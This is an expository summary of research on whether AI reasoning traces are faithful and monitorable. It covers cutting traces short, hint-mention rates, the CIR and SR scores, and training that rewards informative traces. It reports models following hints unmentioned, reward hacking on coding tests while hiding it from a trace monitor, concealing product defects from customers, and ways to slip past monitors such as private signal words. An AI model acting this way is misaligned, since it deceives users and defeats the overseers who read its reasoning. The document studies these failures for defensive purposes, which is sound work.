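Cutting the trace short tests whether the answer depends on it. Suppose a model takes four written steps to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Researchers cut the trace after each step and make the model answer immediately. If the probability of "30 cm" is 20% after each of the first three steps and 95% after the fourth, the answer depended on nearly the whole trace. If it is 95% from the start, the answer was set before the model wrote the steps.

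This test can't detect a cause that the trace leaves out. If a hint leads a model to look for an argument for C, the answer may depend on every step of that argument even though the trace never mentions the hint. Even when the answer depends on the text, the text's meaning may not matter, since irrelevant traces helped some of the maze networks. And a trace that makes no difference to the answer may still describe the calculation correctly, if the network did the same calculation internally.

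### Hints under outcome supervision

Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 with several kinds of hint, some correct and some deliberately wrong. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For hints presented as unauthorised access to the answer, which the model could decide whether to use, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

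The researchers thought outcome supervision on harder problems might help, because a model that has to rely on its trace to solve a problem might also become more likely to write down what influenced it. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, and its rate of mentioning hints rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But the gains soon levelled off, and the rate never passed 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA. If the 63% rise took the MMLU rate to 28%, the rate started at about 17%, so the training added only about 11 percentage points.

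Outcome supervision gives a model no direct reason to state what drove its answer. If a hint supplies the answer, the trace earns the same reward whether or not it mentions the hint. When Anthropic rewarded models for wrong answers that matched a hint, the models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the test environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. For example, if a question asked which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases cancer risk, and a hint pointed to fish, a model might argue at length for fish and never mention the hint.

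In these cases the model can easily leave the hint out of its trace, because it can copy the hinted answer without writing anything about it. Anthropic notes that the questions were not hard enough to require a trace, and that a model doing a harder task might be unable to avoid writing its real reasoning. A hack that takes many steps of planning could be easier to spot than a hint. Even so, the low rates mean that a trace with no sign of cheating is poor evidence that the model didn't cheat.

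There is also an argument for outcome supervision. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI argues that reinforcement learning searches for traces that help a model earn its reward, and never punishes the model for what it writes in them. Monitorability is how well someone reading a trace can detect or predict properties of the model's behaviour. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that outcome-based training can increase it. The increase was negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and training with longer contexts could reduce the gains even when it improved performance. More monitorable models often paid less attention to the trace when writing the answer. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this suggests that a trace can become easier to monitor without becoming more important to the answer.

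### Causal importance and sufficiency

OpenAI's argument applies only when a trace helps the model earn its reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures to check how often traces do this.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) turns the cutting test into a number. If pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens of a trace, and the whole trace has T tokens, then

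CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It is 0 when they are equal and, with natural logarithms, at most 0.69. For probabilities of 20% and 95%, it is 0.33. If we measure the triangle trace once per step instead of once per token, its CIR is 3 × 0.33 / 4 = 0.25. A model that was 95% sure from the start would score 0.

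Because CIR is an average over the trace, it also depends on when the answer is settled. If a model finds the answer in the second of ten steps and spends the other eight checking it, its CIR is only about 0.03, even though the second step was essential. A low score can therefore mean that the answer was settled before the trace began or early in the trace.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace makes sense without the question. Yu and colleagues remove any statement of the answer from the trace, then give it to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. "Take the square root of 25 + 144, then add 5 and 12" would probably pass, while "use the properties of right triangles to find the perimeter" would not. SR measures how complete and clear a trace is, not whether the model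 that wrote it relied on it. A clear trace with a mistake can also pass, because neither answer has to be right.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of generated puzzle. Accuracy improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Initial and final scores correlated at 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR, so traces that were important or clear before training tended to stay that way. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

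The researchers then trained the same model to answer directly. Models with traces finished about 5 points behind those without on tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, and 18 points ahead on tasks where at least one measure had ended high. This makes the low scores more convincing, because the model could learn those tasks just as well without writing any steps. When trained with traces, the model kept writing out slopes and equations in geometry, but in matrix-rearrangement puzzles its traces shrank to general plans while its accuracy improved.

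### A few example traces, or an added reward

A model may write useless traces because it seldom produces a useful one for reinforcement learning to reward. To test this, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero, such as rotating a matrix, counting bits and solving small sudokus. They fine-tuned the model on a few traces by o3-mini, a stronger model that they had asked to explain each solution as if to a student. The loss covered only the trace and not the separate answer after it. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards followed. These are approximate averages at the end:

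| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the example traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of traces. After fine-tuning, the model listed the matrix after each operation instead of restating the task.

A small amount of trace supervision changed what the model later learned from outcomes alone. It is less clear which feature of the traces was responsible. The traces came from a stronger model and may have taught the trained model how to do the tasks. A complete trace also usually contains the answer, even if the loss excludes the separate answer. Fine-tuning on 64 traces with the same layout but from other problems would show how much of the effect came from the layout.

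Yu and colleagues also got higher scores without any example traces. They added either measure to the reward:

reward = outcome score + α × SR, or reward = outcome score + β × CIR.

Setting α or β to 1 generally raised both CIR and SR, whichever of them the reward included, and left accuracy about the same as with outcome rewards alone. Similarly, in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, rewarding a chess model's stated win rates made its moves more consistent with those rates but hardly more accurate.

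A model can sometimes raise such a score without becoming more faithful. It could raise SR by copying the question into the trace, so the researchers also measured SR after removing paraphrases of the question, and still found gains. It could raise CIR by delaying the step that settles the answer, but the traces also gained task-specific steps, which suggests that delay does not fully explain the rise in CIR.

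### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Yu and colleagues' added rewards require a task whose answers a program can check. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate training stage that uses no correct answers, labels of good behaviour or verdicts from a monitor. This stage rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output.

They measure this by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model writes an honest program for a certain coding problem half the time and a hack the other half. Someone who knows only the problem has one bit of uncertainty about which the model will write, as with a coin toss.

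- If a plan to special-case the tests comes before every hack and never before an honest program, reading the trace removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 bit.
- If the trace points to the right kind of program 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.
- If the same boilerplate comes before both kinds of program, it is 0.

In training, the model makes n attempts at each prompt x, and each attempt i has a trace zᵢ and an output oᵢ. The reward compares how probable the output is after its own trace with how probable it is, on average, after all the traces:

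rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [ ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ].

Here π is the model's probability and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose two of four traces plan a hack, the other two plan an honest program, and the model carries out its plan 90% of the time. A hack then has a probability of 0.9 after the first two traces and 0.1 after the other two, which averages to 0.5. The part in square brackets is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. It would be 0 if all four traces were interchangeable.

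The researchers cap the reward so that training concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the traces. They also limit how far the model may change the outputs that follow a given trace. Without this limit, it could learn a private code, such as opening with "Okay" before a hack and "Sure" before an honest program. The opening word would then provide a full bit of information, but only to someone who knew the code. In their earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar and colleagues showed that monitoring requires some mutual information, but that this is not sufficient because the monitor may fail to extract it.

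A monitor could have supplied the reward instead, but that would give the model something specific to evade. Penalising unwelcome thoughts can stop a model from expressing them without stopping the behaviour. This happened in a small Google training run, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

The information reward can improve a trace in two ways. Under revelation, the model behaves as before but writes down what it is doing. Under replacement, it shifts to other behaviour that its traces already describe well. The objective doesn't favour either, so a model that cheats could in principle keep cheating and say so in its traces, or start doing the task properly.

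### Repairing degraded traces

Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on models whose traces earlier training had made less useful. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that they had trained to write shorter traces. A separate model graded the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On science questions, shortening had lowered the average grade from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss, raising the average to about 3.66, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. This improvement was modest because the loss was small. On competition mathematics, the training recovered only 24% of the loss.

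A harder case was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on coding tests while hiding it from a monitor that read its traces. The table shows averages over several training runs. The last two columns give the share of hacks the monitor caught and the share of other programs it wrongly flagged.

| Training | Hacks (%) | Correct programs (%) | Hacks caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
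|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Information reward without the limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With the limit, hacks that the monitor missed fell from about 85% to about 17% of programs. Without the limit, hacking fell further, but more than two-thirds of the programs were neither hacks nor correct, and the results varied widely between runs.

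The reward does not measure whether code is correct, so the increase in correct programs needs another explanation. Anwar and colleagues swapped traces between the models from before and after training. Most of the gain came from new traces that the original model would also have followed with correct code. When the trace was fixed, changing which model wrote the code made little difference. The gain is therefore mainly replacement. The experiment is also good evidence that the traces affected the programs, because swapping a trace is a direct intervention.

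In the last of these tests, GPT-OSS-120B played a customer-support agent. Training on invented documents had taught it to conceal product defects. The documents also described a monitor that might read its traces. The model learned to hide its reasoning without seeing any examples of hidden reasoning. Before the new training, when a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. Afterwards, the model denied defects 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Undetected denials therefore fell from about 34% of responses to under 2%.

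These results may depend partly on how the researchers made the models worse. GPT-OSS-120B disclosed defects 98.8% of the time before it read the documents, so the new training may have restored a habit that the documents had suppressed but not removed. A model that had never been honest about defects might become more open about its plans but still lie to customers.

### Models with ordinary traces

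Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose traces they had not degraded, using three sets of harmful requests. They cut its traces at various points, had the model continue, and tested how well two predictors could tell whether the response would be safe. One was a language model that read the partial trace. The other was a probe, a simple classifier that read the reasoning model's internal activity at the same point. Random guessing would score 50%.

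| Requests | Unsafe responses (%) | Accuracy of the reader (%) | Accuracy of the probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7 → 19.0 | 63.8 → 74.6 | 71.4 → 80.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1 → 22.4 | 68.1 → 73.4 | 74.1 → 77.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9 → 22.8 | 64.5 → 69.8 | 68.5 → 73.6 |

Prediction improved on all three sets, including SORRY-Bench, where the rate of unsafe responses barely changed, so the training did more than make the model safer. The probe still did better than the reader on every set. The model's internal activity may have contained relevant information missing from the text, or the probe may simply have benefited from learning from labelled examples.

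There is less evidence that the traces became more important to the answers. The researchers counted traces with at least one consequential span, meaning a stretch of text that changes the probability of the trace's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. On science questions, the share of such traces rose from 41.9% to 45.5% in the model with ordinary traces. On ethical judgements with a cue that favoured one answer, it rose from 24% to 32%. Most traces still had no consequential span after training. The 95% intervals overlap in both cases, and the traces also became much longer, which gave them more chances to contain such a span.

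### Whether an informative trace is a faithful one

Anwar and colleagues describe monitorability as weaker than complete faithfulness, and the cancer question illustrates the difference. If a model follows the hint but writes a long argument for fish, its trace predicts its answer perfectly. A trace that read "the hint points to fish, so I'll choose that" would predict the answer equally well. The information reward is no higher for the honest trace, so a model could earn the full reward and still fail the hint test every time.

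A faithful trace can also receive zero reward. If a model always gives 30 cm for the triangle, in the same words, the output has no uncertainty for the trace to reduce. The reward is then zero whether or not the trace describes the calculation correctly, so the method can teach a model something only where its outputs vary.

A trace that reliably predicts sabotage may be enough to tell whether an agent is about to sabotage a program, even if the trace gives a false motive. But the motive matters for judging whether the same agent would behave well in a new situation, because two models with different motives may act alike in the situations already tested. In a summary of the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that the training made traces and outputs more consistent in all their settings. This is useful, but a consistent trace may still be a rationalisation.

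### Control over what traces say

All of these methods would be less useful if models could control what they wrote in their traces while still solving the task. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March 2026, measured this ability by, for example, telling models to solve a science problem while writing the trace only in lowercase letters or without a certain keyword. The 13 models tested followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

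Those results suggested that reinforcement learning makes traces harder to control. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) finds that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. The earlier result came from a small model trained on one subject, so it may not hold for other kinds of training. Low control is also not universal, as Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its traces, more than any other current model.

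The finding about model-generated data matters for trace supervision because developers often fine-tune on traces that a model wrote under special instructions, as in deliberative alignment. This plausibly gives a model practice in controlling what it writes in its trace, although most model-generated data isn't written under such instructions. A model that can control its trace also won't necessarily use this ability to deceive, and following an instruction to write in lowercase is much easier than hiding a plan while carrying it out.

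OpenAI also measured how well models solve problems without writing a trace, and found that this improves as base models get better at predicting text. A model that can do more in its internal layers needs its trace less, as in the puzzles where Yu and colleagues found a CIR near zero. OpenAI concludes that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more capable, though it calls both measures imperfect proxies.

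Training for informative traces teaches a model to change what it writes, so it risked increasing the model's control over its traces. Anwar and colleagues tested this on science questions and found no meaningful increase after accounting for trace length.
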